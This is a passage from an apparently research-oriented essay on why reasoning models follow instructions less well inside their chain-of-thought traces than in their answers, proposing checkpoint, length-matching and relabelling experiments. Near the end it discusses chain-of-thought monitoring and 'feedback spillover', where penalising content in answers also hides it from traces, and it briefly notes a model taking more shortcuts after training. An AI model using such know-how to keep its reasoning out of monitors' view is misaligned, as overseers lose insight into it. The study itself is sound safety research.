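| Think 32B | IFEval | 83.7 | 82.3 | 89.0 |
| Think 32B | IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 |

If compliance in answer text rises as much as the IFEval score does, the 7B model's control gap will widen by about 12 points during RL even if its trace control doesn't change.

#### RL without SFT

The RL-Zero branch applies RL directly to the 7-billion-parameter base model, so it rules out SFT and preference tuning as causes. The announcement of *Olmo 3* lists four series of checkpoints, trained on maths, code, instruction following and general chat. The Allen Institute later added longer maths and code runs. The maths series is the closest to outcome-only RL. If control falls in that series, it can fall without SFT.

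Accuracy in the maths run rose sharply over the first couple of hundred steps and slowly after that. If KL kept growing at a steadier rate, a fall in control caused by selection would happen mostly near the beginning, while one caused by drift would be spread over the whole run.

RL-Zero also has limits. The Olmo team used plain prompts without thinking markers, because these prompts worked much better on a base model that had rarely seen such formatting. The experimenter would therefore have to define the trace, perhaps as everything before the final answer. That makes the usual control gap hard to measure, but it also rules out the markers as the cause of any fall in control. The branch doesn't remove all earlier exposure to reasoning text, since midtraining deliberately included thinking traces. The base model may also follow so few instructions about its trace that control has no room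 to fall. A small pilot test could check this before the full sweep.

A smaller problem is that nobody documented the step at which the final RL-Zero model was saved, as *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) notes. That paper uses these checkpoints to trace where reasoning models get the word "Wait". The final model was saved after step 1,900, so a plot can show it as the last point, but its exact position on the horizontal axis is unknown.

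#### A longer run of the same RL

The two 32-billion-parameter models provide an unusually clean test of whether more RL reduces control, because they differ only in how long the RL run lasted. After releasing Olmo 3 Think 32B, the team resumed the same run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, with further passes over the same data, and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think 32B.

Van Deventer and colleagues tested the later model and found average compliance of 2.9% on their eight tasks. The earlier model's score on the same tasks is missing. If it were clearly higher, that would be good evidence that the extra RL reduced control. If it were also about 3%, then either the model lost control earlier in training or it never had any.

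Van Deventer and colleagues also found that Olmo 3.1 Think 32B assigns "Okay" a 99.5% probability as the first word of an ordinary trace, and 98.5% when the prompt contains a trace instruction. For Qwen3-32B the figures are 99.9% and 99.4%. Olmo 3 may have picked up this opening before RL from traces written by other models. Its preference pairs, for example, contain traces from Qwen3-32B. This would be a simpler explanation than separate RL runs happening to push two models to almost the same opening. If so, the SFT or preference-tuned checkpoint should already open nearly every trace with "Okay", and RL can't be the cause. A few hundred short samples per checkpoint would be enough to check this.

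*Olmo 3* also describes 1,000-step RL runs on the 7B model that start from either the SFT checkpoint or the preference-tuned one. Comparing the models' control over their reasoning text after these runs would show whether the preference stage's effect on control lasts through RL.

### Trace control across commercial releases

Without a sweep, people tend to compare successive commercial models. Nishimura-Gasparian cites scores for three OpenAI releases, and OpenAI's system cards provide later ones for particular trace lengths:

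| Model | Cited by Nishimura-Gasparian | Traces of about 5,000 tokens | Traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | – | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.0% | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.4% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 0.7% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 1.3% | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 60.9% |

The drop in the table between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 may not reflect a loss of control, because a difference in trace length could produce a drop that large in a model that hadn't changed. The later figures apply to traces of a particular length, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 16.1% on short traces and 1.3% on long ones. GPT-5.4 was also the first model for which OpenAI included the measure in a system card, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*.

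The scores in each column mostly rise. If OpenAI gave each model more RL than the one before, the rule "more RL means less control" has been poor at predicting how the next release would score. But the description of Astra's training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives no figure for the amount of RL, so that assumption is hard to check.

The rise also doesn't refute the causal claim, because these releases aren't checkpoints of one training run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to new work in pretraining, RL and alignment. According to the system card, the alignment changes ranged from what the pretraining data contained to how responses were graded in RL. Any of these changes could raise trace control by more than additional RL lowers it.

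The architecture may also have changed. The news site Forkast reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, in which a model passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it writes a token. A model that does more of its work internally might depend less on the wording of its trace, and could then write in capitals or in Spanish with little loss of accuracy. This is speculation, but it illustrates how control could rise for reasons unrelated to the amount of RL.

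The scores for older models can also change. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its comparison figures may come from later versions of those models than it tested at launch. To measure how RL affects trace control in its own models, OpenAI would have to score checkpoints from a single run, and nobody outside the company has them.

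## Is the loss only a by-product of longer traces?

Even a checkpoint sweep over a single RL run is hard to interpret if traces get longer during training, because longer traces could themselves reduce control in two ways. The model has more sentences in which to break the instruction (exposure), and the instruction is further back in the context (distance).

### Exposure and distance

If each sentence has a constant 2% risk of breaking the instruction, length alone lowers compliance from about 67% ($0.98^{20}$) in a 20-sentence trace to about 13% ($0.98^{100}$) in a 100-sentence trace.

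More generally, let $h(t)$ be the chance that sentence $t$ breaks the instruction when all earlier sentences complied. The chance that a trace of $L$ sentences complies is

$$C(L) = \prod_{t=1}^{L}\big(1-h(t)\big)$$

If only exposure matters, $h$ is the same for every sentence. If distance matters as well, $h$ rises with $t$.

A longer trace creates more chances to break some instructions but not others. "Use no commas" applies to every sentence, so each added sentence is another chance to fail. A disclaimer at the end applies to one sentence, so a longer trace adds no chances to fail, though it could still hurt compliance by putting more text between the instruction and the disclaimer. "Include this word" becomes easier to satisfy by chance, because a longer trace has more places where the word might turn up. If compliance with all three falls as traces lengthen, the added chances to fail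 can't be the whole cause.

Word limits don't belong in this analysis because a long trace breaks them by definition. They can also distort other comparisons. When Kwon and colleagues told models that their traces had broken the instruction and let them try again, compliance rose by 16.6 points on average. The gain was especially large for word limits, partly because models often wrote less the second time.

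The constant-risk model is too simple for real data. If every token carried the same risk, GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 16.1% on traces of roughly 1,000 tokens would fall to $0.161^5$, about 0.01%, at 5,000 tokens, but OpenAI measured 1.3%. This is probably because the benchmark mixes instructions the model breaks almost at once with others it rarely breaks, and most of the long compliant traces come from the second kind.

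This mixture can also hide a distance effect. The traces most likely to fail do so early, leaving the safer ones. The violation rate among traces that are still compliant can then fall with position, even if the risk is rising within each trace. Counting all violations at each position, in every trace, avoids this problem. But one violation may make the next more likely, so those counts can rise with position even without a distance effect.

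### Four ways to match length

#### Sorting finished traces into bins

The easiest method is to sort finished traces by length and compare compliance within each bin. Fu and colleagues did this for three models, including Qwen3-32B, and linked longer traces to lower compliance. Their benchmark, MathIF, has 420 maths problems, each with one to three constraints, such as avoiding commas or ending with a set phrase. These constraints apply to the response, not specifically to the trace.

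However, nobody assigned those trace lengths. Hard problems get longer traces, and difficulty may lower compliance in ways unrelated to length. Qwen3-32B met every constraint on 73% of MathIF's school arithmetic problems and 18% of its AIME competition problems, so the short and long bins probably contain quite different questions. Failed attempts are also longer. *FastCuRL* (2025) found that wrong answers to an AIME problem were almost always longer on average than right answers to the same problem.

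Comparing models from before and after RL adds another bias, because training changes how long the traces are. *FastCuRL* used RL to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The starting model writes 50.5% more than the RL-trained one, so a typical length for the RL-trained model is short for the starting model. A bin at that length therefore compares ordinary problems for the RL-trained model with easier ones for the starting model, and RL would appear to damage control even if it had no effect. When RL lengthens traces, the bias reverses and can hide a real loss.

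Comparing traces of similar length on the same question removes much of this bias, but not all of it, because a trace that is unusually short for its question may differ from the others in more than length. Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) found in *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* that compliance fell with length in every model and differed between models within the same length bins.

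#### Scoring a fixed opening window

A better method is to score only the first 20 sentences of every trace. Exposure and distance are then equal for all checkpoints, and the only traces left out because of their length are the few that stop before sentence 20. If longer traces are the whole cause of the loss, the score in this window should stay the same throughout RL.

The window can't measure compliance with an instruction about the end of the trace. It also misses losses that appear only later, so its score needs to be reported alongside the score for the whole trace. The start of a trace also differs from the rest because models often restate the task there, which makes an instruction to omit a word unusually easy to break.

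#### Capping the trace at inference

The experimenter could instead stop every trace after, say, 1,000 tokens. If the model isn't told about the cap, it writes the same first 1,000 tokens as it would without one, so the trace score is the same as with a window of that size. The cap only adds information about the answer, which it tends to make worse. *L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) compared a method that forces traces to stop with a model trained to write to a requested length. At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, accuracy was 20 to 25 points lower with forced stops than with the trained model.

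Their trained model, L1, could be more useful than a cap. It follows prompts such as "Think for 1024 tokens", missing the requested length by about 3% on average on maths problems. An experimenter could pick the requested length at random for each question and add a second instruction about the trace, such as to avoid commas. Length would then explain any difference in compliance between the lengths, because neither the questions nor the weights differ. Changing the reasoning effort also keeps the weights fixed, and Nishimura-Gasparian found that it affects compliance in GPT-OSS models, but it controls length less precisely.

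In this experiment, the model must follow two instructions at once, and it may do worse at both when the requested length is awkward. L1 also has only 1.5 billion parameters, so a pilot would have to find trace instructions that it follows often enough for a drop in compliance to be measurable.

#### Training with a length limit

The method that takes the most compute is to train two copies of a checkpoint on the same questions, with a length limit in one run. This tests whether learning to write long traces damages the model. Scoring both copies on the same opening window separates that question from whether long traces comply less often. If the copy trained without a limit does worse even in the first 20 sentences, long traces during training must have harmed control by some route other than exposure or distance at test time.

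A length limit makes the reward depend on the trace's length, so the limited run is no longer strictly outcome-only RL. The limited copy may also learn less, because when all attempts at a question overrun the limit, they all score zero and the comparison within the group produces no update. It could then keep its control simply because it moved less from its starting point, so the experimenter needs to match the two copies by KL from that point here too.

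Penalising length can change other behaviour too. In the blog post *side effects of length penalty in rl*, the experimenters trained Qwen3-4B on maths problems with a penalty on the length of correct responses. The model became more inclined to take shortcuts, and it refused more often on tasks involving fraud or deception. They found no critically bad side effects, but these changes mean that a length-limited run differs from ordinary training in more than the length of its traces.

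### Separating distance from exposure

All four methods match exposure and distance together. The experimenter can separate them by restating the instruction partway through the trace. The model writes 50 sentences, the experimenter inserts a reminder into a randomly chosen half of the traces, and the model writes 50 more. If only exposure matters, the later sentences carry the same risk of a violation with or without the reminder. If distance matters, the violation rate should drop after the reminder and then climb again.

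Suppose the risk rises steadily from 1% at the first sentence to 3% at the hundredth. Without a reminder, about 28% of the traces still compliant at the pause would stay compliant to the end. If the reminder resets the risk to 1% and it then climbs at the same rate, about 47% would. With a constant risk of 2%, 36% would in both groups. Scoring only the second half keeps failures before the pause from diluting any difference between the groups.

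The reminder has to be designed with some care:

- Its style can act as an example. If the instruction is to write in capitals, a reminder in capitals gives the model compliant text to continue. The comparison group should therefore get an unrelated sentence in capitals, not an uninterrupted trace.
- It may contain the forbidden word, so the scoring program must skip the inserted text.
- It might help through repetition alone. A third group should see the instruction twice in the prompt and get no reminder later.

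Another way to vary distance is to put several thousand tokens of irrelevant text between the instruction and the question. This keeps the number of sentences in which the model can fail about the same, as long as the extra text doesn't change how much the model writes.

In a related experiment on responses, Fu and colleagues added the word "Wait" and repeated the constraint at the end of the trace, before the model wrote its answer. The share of responses that met every constraint rose from 43.8% to 59.3% for Qwen3-32B and from 17.1% to 21.7% for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Maths accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8% for the larger model and from 31.7% to 22.4% for the smaller one.

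They read this as support for the distance explanation, and it may well be. But no group had the constraint repeated further from the answer, so repetition alone could have produced the gain. The reminder also came after the reasoning was finished, so it couldn't have improved control of the trace.

### MathIF's length experiments

Fu and colleagues also changed the length of the trace directly. They used budget forcing, which makes the model continue by adding "Wait" whenever it is about to stop reasoning. When they increased the number of forced continuations from two to eight for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on school arithmetic problems, the average share of constraints that a response satisfied fell steadily.

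This is better evidence than the bins because the questions and weights stay the same. But a model made to reconsider an easy problem eight times after solving it is writing text it would not normally produce, and that text may weaken its control for reasons other than length.

Repeating the experiment for trace control would require measuring the violation rate per sentence in the added text instead of whole-trace compliance. Once a trace contains a comma, no continuation can make it comply with "use no commas", so whole-trace compliance can only fall or stay level as forced text is added.

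In the training version, Fu and colleagues continued RL on the same model with a reward for correct answers only, and gave no reward to responses that exceeded a limit:

| Limit during RL (tokens) | Responses meeting all constraints | Average share of constraints met | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further RL | 17.1% | 36.6% | 36.1% |
| 1,000 | 19.0% | 39.9% | 28.7% |
| 2,000 | 16.4% | 36.8% | 36.3% |
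| 4,000 | 16.9% | 35.9% | 40.0% |
| 8,000 | 14.3% | 34.1% | 39.8% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that training which favours longer traces harms instruction-following. The trend is in that direction, but the differences are small. In the second column, the shortest and longest limits differ by only 20 of 420 responses, a little under two standard errors if the two sets of responses are treated as independent. The model trained with the 8,000-token limit scored just 12 responses lower than the starting model.

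The run with the 1,000-token limit is also an odd comparison. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averages 5,399 tokens per response on the MATH500 test set. Most attempts would therefore have exceeded the limit at first and received no reward. The model trained with this limit kept the most compliance, but it may have received the fewest useful updates, so drift could also explain the result.

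MathIF's limit of 16,384 tokens per response probably adds to the apparent effect. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* reports that the same model averages 16,531 tokens on AIME 2024, so MathIF must have cut off many of its AIME responses before they reached an answer. A response that is cut off can't end with a required phrase, however well the model follows instructions. A model that writes less would score better on those items without having any more control.

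### DeepScaleR and L1

MathIF also includes a family of 1.5-billion-parameter models in which later models were trained from earlier ones. The first, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had SFT on DeepSeek-R1's traces but no RL. According to Agentica's *DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview*, Agentica then trained this model with RL to produce the next one, DeepScaleR. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, plus a KL penalty, and Agentica raised the length limit in stages from 8,000 to 24,000 tokens.

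Aggarwal and Welleck then trained DeepScaleR for 700 steps to produce L1-Exact, and L1-Exact for another 120 steps to produce L1-Max. L1-Exact aims for the requested length, while L1-Max treats it as an upper limit. For accuracy, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested all four side by side:

| Model | Trained from | MathIF: all constraints met | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
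| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | a Qwen2.5 model | 17.14% | 28.7% |
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 14.52% | 37.0% |
| L1-Exact | DeepScaleR | 19.76% | 24.4% |
| L1-Max | L1-Exact | 19.76% | 27.7% |

Compliance fell after RL with a generous length limit and recovered after RL that taught the model to write less. Trace length could explain both changes, but the recovery could also come from practice at obeying, because the L1 models earned reward for following an instruction about the trace. L1-Exact earned 1 point for a correct answer and lost 0.3 points for being 1,000 tokens away from the requested length. This practice could have raised its MathIF score even if shorter traces did nothing, and some of MathIF's constraints are themselves about length.

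The accuracy figures also make this sequence poor evidence for choosing between length and selection. L1-Exact seems to have lost the AIME gains that DeepScaleR made, although the figures have error margins of about 3 to 7 points. Compliance fell when accuracy rose and recovered when accuracy fell, which a trade-off between the two would also produce.

DeepScaleR may not write longer traces than its parent. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* reports that ordinary GRPO, applied to the same starting model, lengthened responses from 5,399 to 7,138 tokens on MATH500 but shortened them from 16,531 to 13,054 on AIME 2024. If DeepScaleR changed in the same way, and longer traces explain the loss of compliance, then compliance should fall on MATH500 but not on AIME. Fu and colleagues' results fit this pattern, with compliant responses falling from 11 to 9 out of 90 on MATH500 and staying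 at 7 out of 60 on AIME, but a drop of two responses is far too small to support a conclusion.

The same study contains a better pair of models for testing trace control. Ordinary GRPO training of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B produced a model with 39.6% accuracy on AIME 2024 and an average of 13,054 tokens per response. The study's own method, GR³, which rescales rewards to discourage unnecessary length, produced one with 45.2% accuracy and 8,381 tokens. GR³ doesn't train the model to obey a length given in the prompt, so it avoids L1's main confound. If longer traces cause the loss of control, the GR³ model should control its trace better. Selection gives no reason to expect this, because the GR³ model is also more accurate. Nobody appears to have published this comparison.

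### Harder questions

In ReasonIF, Kwon and colleagues checked whether longer traces could explain why trace compliance falls on harder questions. They recomputed each model's correlation between trace compliance and accuracy, controlling for trace length.

The correlation dropped from 0.86 to 0.34 for Qwen3-235B and from 0.39 to 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1, so longer traces may account for much of the pattern in those two models. It dropped less for GLM-4.5-Air, from 0.77 to 0.60. It barely changed for the two GPT-OSS models and the 14-billion-parameter R1 distillation, and rose slightly for GPT-OSS-120B, from 0.77 to 0.79. In these three models, hard questions seem to lower compliance through something other than longer traces.

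Each of these correlations uses only five points, one per question set. With five points and one variable held constant, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level, and only GPT-OSS-20B's does, at 0.99. The adjustment also assumes a straight-line relationship between length and compliance, whereas the exposure model predicts a curve.

A stronger test would give the model each question twice, once with a worked solution in the prompt and once without. The solution makes the problem easier without changing the question or the instruction. It would probably also shorten the trace, so the comparison should use only the first 20 sentences. If the solution raises compliance in those sentences, difficulty affects compliance even when length is equal.

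### Results that would decide the matter

Take a checkpoint whose traces average 50 sentences before RL, with 40% of them compliant. With a constant risk, that means 1.8% per sentence, and about 69% of traces comply through the first 20 sentences. RL then doubles the average length to 100 sentences. These are some of the results that could follow:

| Whole traces compliant after RL | Compliant through sentence 20 | Interpretation |
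|---|---|---|
| 16% | 69% | Exposure explains the whole loss |
| 8% | 69% | Exposure and distance both contribute |
| 10% | 63% | Length is a partial cause, but risk per sentence has also risen |
| 10% | 12% | Length is not the main cause |

The last result would refute the length explanation for that model and instruction, because nearly all the failures would happen in text that is neither longer nor further from the instruction than the matching text before RL. The third result would leave length as a partial cause, and most of the loss would still come from the extra sentences.

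The 16% figure depends on the constant-risk model, which OpenAI's results suggest is unrealistic when a test mixes instructions. The comparison in the middle column doesn't depend on that model, so it should be given more weight.

A fall in control without longer traces would also refute the explanation, and existing models may already allow that test. *FastCuRL*'s RL-trained model writes shorter traces than its parent, so an experimenter could give both the same questions and trace instructions. If the RL-trained model complies less often, neither exposure nor distance can be the reason. If it complies more often, length could still be the cause, and comparing compliance in the opening window would show whether the improvement goes beyond having fewer sentences in which to fail.

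These tests are most useful for instructions such as leaving out a word or avoiding commas, because length can't explain a failure at the first token.

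## Do models ignore instructions because the text is marked as thinking?

The channel explanation is that models have learned to apply instructions only to answer text. It can account for reasoning traces that break an instruction from the first word. To test it, an experimenter has to move the same reasoning across the marker that separates thinking from the answer and check whether compliance changes.

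ReasonIF's gap in control between traces and answers doesn't show whether the thinking label is the cause, because traces usually differ from answers in other ways too. A trace is exploratory, with false starts and second thoughts, while an answer usually presents a finished solution.

### The two-by-two design

A relabelling test crosses the label with the kind of text, which gives four conditions:

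| | Thinking label | Answer label |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory reasoning | An ordinary trace | Thinking is off, and the model works through the problem in its answer |
| Polished exposition | The prompt supplies a solution, and the model writes it up in its trace | The model writes up the same solution in its answer |

The channel explanation predicts that compliance depends on whether the text is marked as thinking, while drift and selection predict that it depends on the kind of text the model is writing. Under selection, writing in capitals makes it harder for the model to find a solution, however the text is marked. Under drift, RL has damaged the weights that the model uses for exploratory reasoning, and the model presumably uses the same weights when it explores a problem in its answer.

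These invented compliance rates show what four possible outcomes would look like:

| Outcome | Exploratory, thinking | Polished, thinking | Exploratory, answer | Polished, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance follows the label | 10% | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Compliance follows the kind of text | 10% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Both matter | 10% | 30% | 35% | 60% |
| Either change is enough | 10% | 55% | 55% | 60% |

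Every row has the same 50-point difference between an ordinary trace and a polished answer, so a benchmark that measures only those two conditions, as ReasonIF mostly does, can't distinguish the rows.

The average effect of changing the label can also mislead, because it hides whether the effect depends on the style of the text. If label and style both matter, changing the label raises compliance by 25 points for exploratory text and 30 for polished text, an average of 27.5. If changing either one is enough to make the model comply, the increases are 45 and 5, an average of 25. In this second case, the model ignores instructions only when the text both reads like a trace and has the thinking label. With 300 questions per condition, the difference between the two label effects has a standard error of about 5 points, so the experiment would easily detect the 40-point difference in the second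 case (45 − 5) but not the 5-point difference in the first (30 − 25).

If compliance depends on the kind of text rather than its label, the channel explanation is wrong for that model and instruction. A label effect is harder to interpret, because outcome-only RL trains exploratory reasoning almost entirely in text marked as thinking. Any loss of compliance it causes might therefore appear only there, and compliance would depend on the label even though drift or selection had caused the loss. Running all four conditions both before and after RL would help, because a label effect that exists before RL must come from earlier training.

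### Thinking switched off

The simplest way to get exploratory reasoning in text marked as the answer is to use a hybrid model, which has thinking and non-thinking modes in one set of weights. The experimenter turns thinking off and asks the model to work step by step in its answer.

Models keep reasoning in their responses when thinking is disabled. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions. With thinking disabled, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote at least one explicit step of inference in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions.

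Reasoning is usually shorter when thinking is off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B averaged 11,394 tokens on AIME 2024 with thinking on and 4,062 with it off, while accuracy fell from 63% to 24%. If every token carried the same risk of breaking the instruction, a model that complied in 25% of the longer texts would comply in about 61% of the shorter ones. That difference could be mistaken for a large effect of marking the text as thinking. Scoring only the first 20 sentences of each text removes the advantage of being shorter.

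The style may also change, since a model that addresses the user directly might write tidier steps. To control for this, the experimenter can take a passage of exploratory reasoning from one trace, place it under each label and let the model continue, so that only the label differs. If the instruction is to omit a word, the passage should not contain that word.

*Path-Lock Expert* (2026) also reports that the non-thinking mode in released hybrid models behaves like a milder form of thinking. If the model partly treats its answer as a reasoning trace, the test will underestimate the effect of the label. Finding no difference would therefore be weaker evidence against the channel explanation than it looks.

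*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) compared Qwen3 models with thinking on and off on IFEval, whose instructions concern the answer. Thinking lowered the overall pass rate by only 0.55 to 3.52 points, but 10–20% of prompts switched between pass and fail. Thinking also changed the length of the answers, and matching for length removed much of, but not all, the decline on instructions about exact wording or format. A relabelling study could use a similar analysis, and should report how many items changed in each direction, because a small average difference can hide many changes.

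### Closing the thinking section at once

Some reasoning models have no switch for turning thinking off. For these, the experimenter can write a very short trace for the model and close it, so that whatever the model writes next is answer text. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) gives a template in which the whole trace reads "Okay, I think I have finished thinking."

Models don't always stop reasoning after the closing marker, as the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) explains. Some continue reasoning in the answer, which is what this test needs. Others continue and then write a second closing marker. They were presumably still treating the text as a reasoning trace, so the experimenter should count those responses separately.

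An almost empty trace is also an unfamiliar format, which might change compliance by itself. To check for this, researchers can close and immediately reopen the trace in a comparison group. Both groups then follow an odd sequence of markers, but only the group whose trace stays closed writes under the answer label. It's better to leave the inserted trace blank than to use the stock sentence, because its normal capitalization could encourage the model to ignore an instruction to write in capitals.

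Moving the reasoning into the answer may remove the stock opening along with the label, because an answer is less likely to begin with "Okay". Either change could then explain a difference in compliance. To separate the two, researchers can start both groups with the same inserted words, "Okay, let's see", and score only the text that follows. If the groups then comply equally often, the opening was responsible for the difference. If the answer group still complies more often, the label itself matters.

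### Renamed markers

The experimenter could instead replace the thinking markers with new ones, such as tags labeled "notes" or "draft". If the model ignores instructions only in text inside the original markers, changing them should restore compliance.

The main confound is that a model that has never seen the new tags may reason less or write more carefully. Testing several names would help control for this, such as a meaningless string, a word that suggests private work and a word that suggests a finished report. If all of them raise compliance equally, the cause could be either the removal of the familiar marker or the unfamiliarity of the new tags. To tell which, a further group should keep the original thinking marker and put an unfamiliar tag just inside it. If only the finished-report tag raises compliance, the model is responding to the name's meaning.

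ReasonIF's answer-side prompts already use custom tags and could provide this test if they were run with thinking switched off. The text between the tags would then be the model's first attempt at the problem.

### Relabelling during training

All these versions test a finished model outside its usual format. A training experiment avoids this by making the model familiar with both formats. It starts from a base model and a set of questions with long worked solutions. For a random half of the questions, the solution appears in the trace, followed by a short answer. For the other half, the trace is empty and the same kind of solution appears as answer text. A flag in the prompt marks which format to use.

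The SFT data should also include ordinary replies that follow formatting instructions because, according to the channel explanation, these replies teach the model where instructions apply. The worked solutions should contain no instructions. After SFT, the experimenter tests the model on new questions in both formats, then repeats the test after outcome-only RL.

If models ignore instructions because the text is marked as thinking, they should follow instructions more often when they reason in the answer. If drift or selection is the cause, compliance should fall by about the same amount in both formats during RL. Questions are assigned to formats at random, so neither their difficulty nor the style of the SFT examples can produce a difference. RL could still make the reasoning longer or tidier in one format, so the fixed window and the shared starting passage remain useful.

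The model might also learn that long reasoning in an answer is a special case, exempt from instructions just as a trace is. Whether it does probably depends on how the training solutions are split between the two formats. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* recommends using more non-thinking examples and training in two phases to separate the modes better, so an experimenter could compare runs with 10%, 50% and 90% of the solutions in the answer rather than the trace. No published study appears to have run this experiment for trace control.

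### Does the answer label restore compliance?

The available results on reasoning in answer text suggest that the thinking label is not the only reason models ignore instructions. Lei and colleagues switched thinking off and told models to give only the answer. Strict versions of this instruction raised the share of open-ended responses that contained only an answer from near zero to roughly 40% across five models whose thinking could be fully disabled. Accuracy fell by about 15 points.

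About 60% of the responses broke an instruction about the answer text. The models also complied much more often when the same questions came with candidate answers. The label was the same with or without the candidates, so something else must have changed compliance, perhaps how much the model needed to work out. This fits the idea behind selection, that models disobey when obeying would hurt their accuracy.

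But an instruction to write no reasoning is an extreme case, because it removes the text that helps the model find the answer. Asking for the same reasoning without commas doesn't necessarily do that, so a relabelling test with ReasonIF's instructions could give a very different result.

*When Thinking Fails* also provides some evidence that the thinking label isn't the only cause. Asking models to reason step by step made them follow instructions less well on two benchmarks, and some of the models had no special training in reasoning. Working through a problem can therefore interfere with following instructions even in models that weren't trained to reason. But these benchmarks score the response as a whole, so they don't measure how well the models controlled the reasoning itself.

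### The fixed-sentence test

The result that most favours the channel explanation comes from a side experiment in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which studies how 12 open models differ in their reasoning. The team wanted to change that reasoning by prompting. As a minimal check, they told the models to begin their thinking with the sentence "I am a large language model" while answering 198 GPQA questions.

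Almost all the models failed to put the sentence near the start of the trace. Only Qwen3-8B and Magistral-Small did so more than half the time, and by a small margin. Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B tended to write it at the start of the answer instead. Qwen3-1.7B almost never wrote it anywhere.

Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B wrote the requested sentence only after the text marked as thinking had ended, so they had evidently registered the instruction and could produce the sentence. If distance from the instruction were the cause, they should have done worse at the start of the answer, which is further from the prompt than the start of the trace. Selection for accuracy doesn't fit well either, because copying six words before starting on a problem should hardly reduce accuracy. A model is also very unlikely to write this sentence by accident.

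However, the kind of text changes at the same point as the label, so a model that follows instructions only in polished exposition would also put the sentence at the start of its answer. Comparing an ordinary trace with an ordinary answer therefore can't distinguish between the two explanations.

A longer stock opening that leads straight into the problem might also explain the failures, but a fixed first word isn't enough. If Qwen3-14B opens its reasoning with "Okay" as consistently as Van Deventer and colleagues found for Qwen3-32B, it can't begin its reasoning with the required sentence, and the next place the sentence could come first is the answer. But Chen and colleagues counted the sentence as being at the beginning if it appeared anywhere in the first 100 words, so a trace could open with "Okay", add the sentence and still pass.

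The model may also have misunderstood the request. Users normally read the answer, so the model might take "begin your thinking with this sentence" to mean that the answer should start that way. ReasonIF's check with named thinking tags is some evidence against this, though only one of the models it covered also appears in Chen and colleagues' study.

Other results from the same experiment are hard to explain by the label alone. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote the sentence in about 90% of its responses, mostly at the end of the trace, which is still marked as thinking. It might have been rehearsing its answer, since Chen and colleagues noticed in a coding task that this model checks the required answer format unusually often. Magistral-Small complied more often on coding questions than on maths, and Qwen3-8B showed the opposite pattern. The label is the same for both subjects, so it can't explain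 those differences.

Chen and colleagues repeated the test with other sentences, including one in which the model promises to check that it understands the question. The same failures occurred, so the original sentence's irrelevance hadn't caused them.

Three more conditions would make the test much more informative:

- Thinking is off, and the model must begin its step-by-step work in the answer with the sentence. If compliance stays low, the label isn't the main cause.
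- The model must write the sentence after the third sentence of its trace. The channel explanation predicts that it will still fail, while the opening explanation predicts that it will do much better.
- The prompt supplies a solution, and the model must begin a polished write-up inside the trace with the sentence. High compliance would point to the kind of text.

After the sentence test failed, Chen and colleagues had Qwen3 models revise their reasoning with thinking switched off. The models summarised their old traces, added or removed steps as instructed, and expanded the result into new traces. Reasoning from these traces raised GPQA accuracy by 3.3–5.7% for three of the four models. The gains were significant compared with traces expanded from unedited summaries, so the edits themselves affected accuracy. But the models were rewriting existing work instead of exploring a new problem,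 so this test also changed both the label and the kind of text at once.

A model that doesn't apply instructions to its reasoning might be attending little to them while it reasons. An experiment that abhayesian describes on the forum LessWrong is consistent with this. Adding a trained steering vector (a fixed list of numbers) to GPT-OSS-20B's internal state raised compliance with formatting instructions outside the training set from 1.6% to 14.3%. Most of the gain came from increased attention to the words that specified the format. An automated research system ran the experiment and people checked it only lightly, so the result needs replication. To show that the thinking label matters, an experiment would also have to find that the model attends more to those words when it writes the same reasoning as answer text than when it writes it as thinking.

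### Can training on answers still change the trace?

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), citing Marks and colleagues, describes "feedback spillover", in which penalising content in the output also reduces it in the trace, either because the two texts are correlated or because the same weights produce both. This suggests that models don't learn to write traces and answers entirely separately, since training on one should then leave the other unchanged.

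A penalty on the answer can affect the trace in two ways. First, the model writes its answer after reading its own trace, so a trace that mentions cheating makes an answer that mentions cheating more likely. Penalizing the answer then also discourages the trace that led to it, and this could happen even if separate weights produced the two texts. Second, the penalty can spill over through weights that the trace and the answer share. Only this second effect would show that the model hasn't learned to treat the channels separately. Thinking behavior leaks into the non-thinking modes of hybrid models, which suggests that the sharing is substantial.

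Spillover and the fixed-sentence result can both be true, because a general habit is different from a rule about when to obey instructions. In an invented example, a word appears in half of a model's traces and half of its answers. Training that penalises the word in answers lowers its frequency to 30% in traces and 10% in answers. An instruction to omit the word then lowers these figures to 29% and 1%. The habit learned in training has carried over to the trace, even though the instruction barely affects it.

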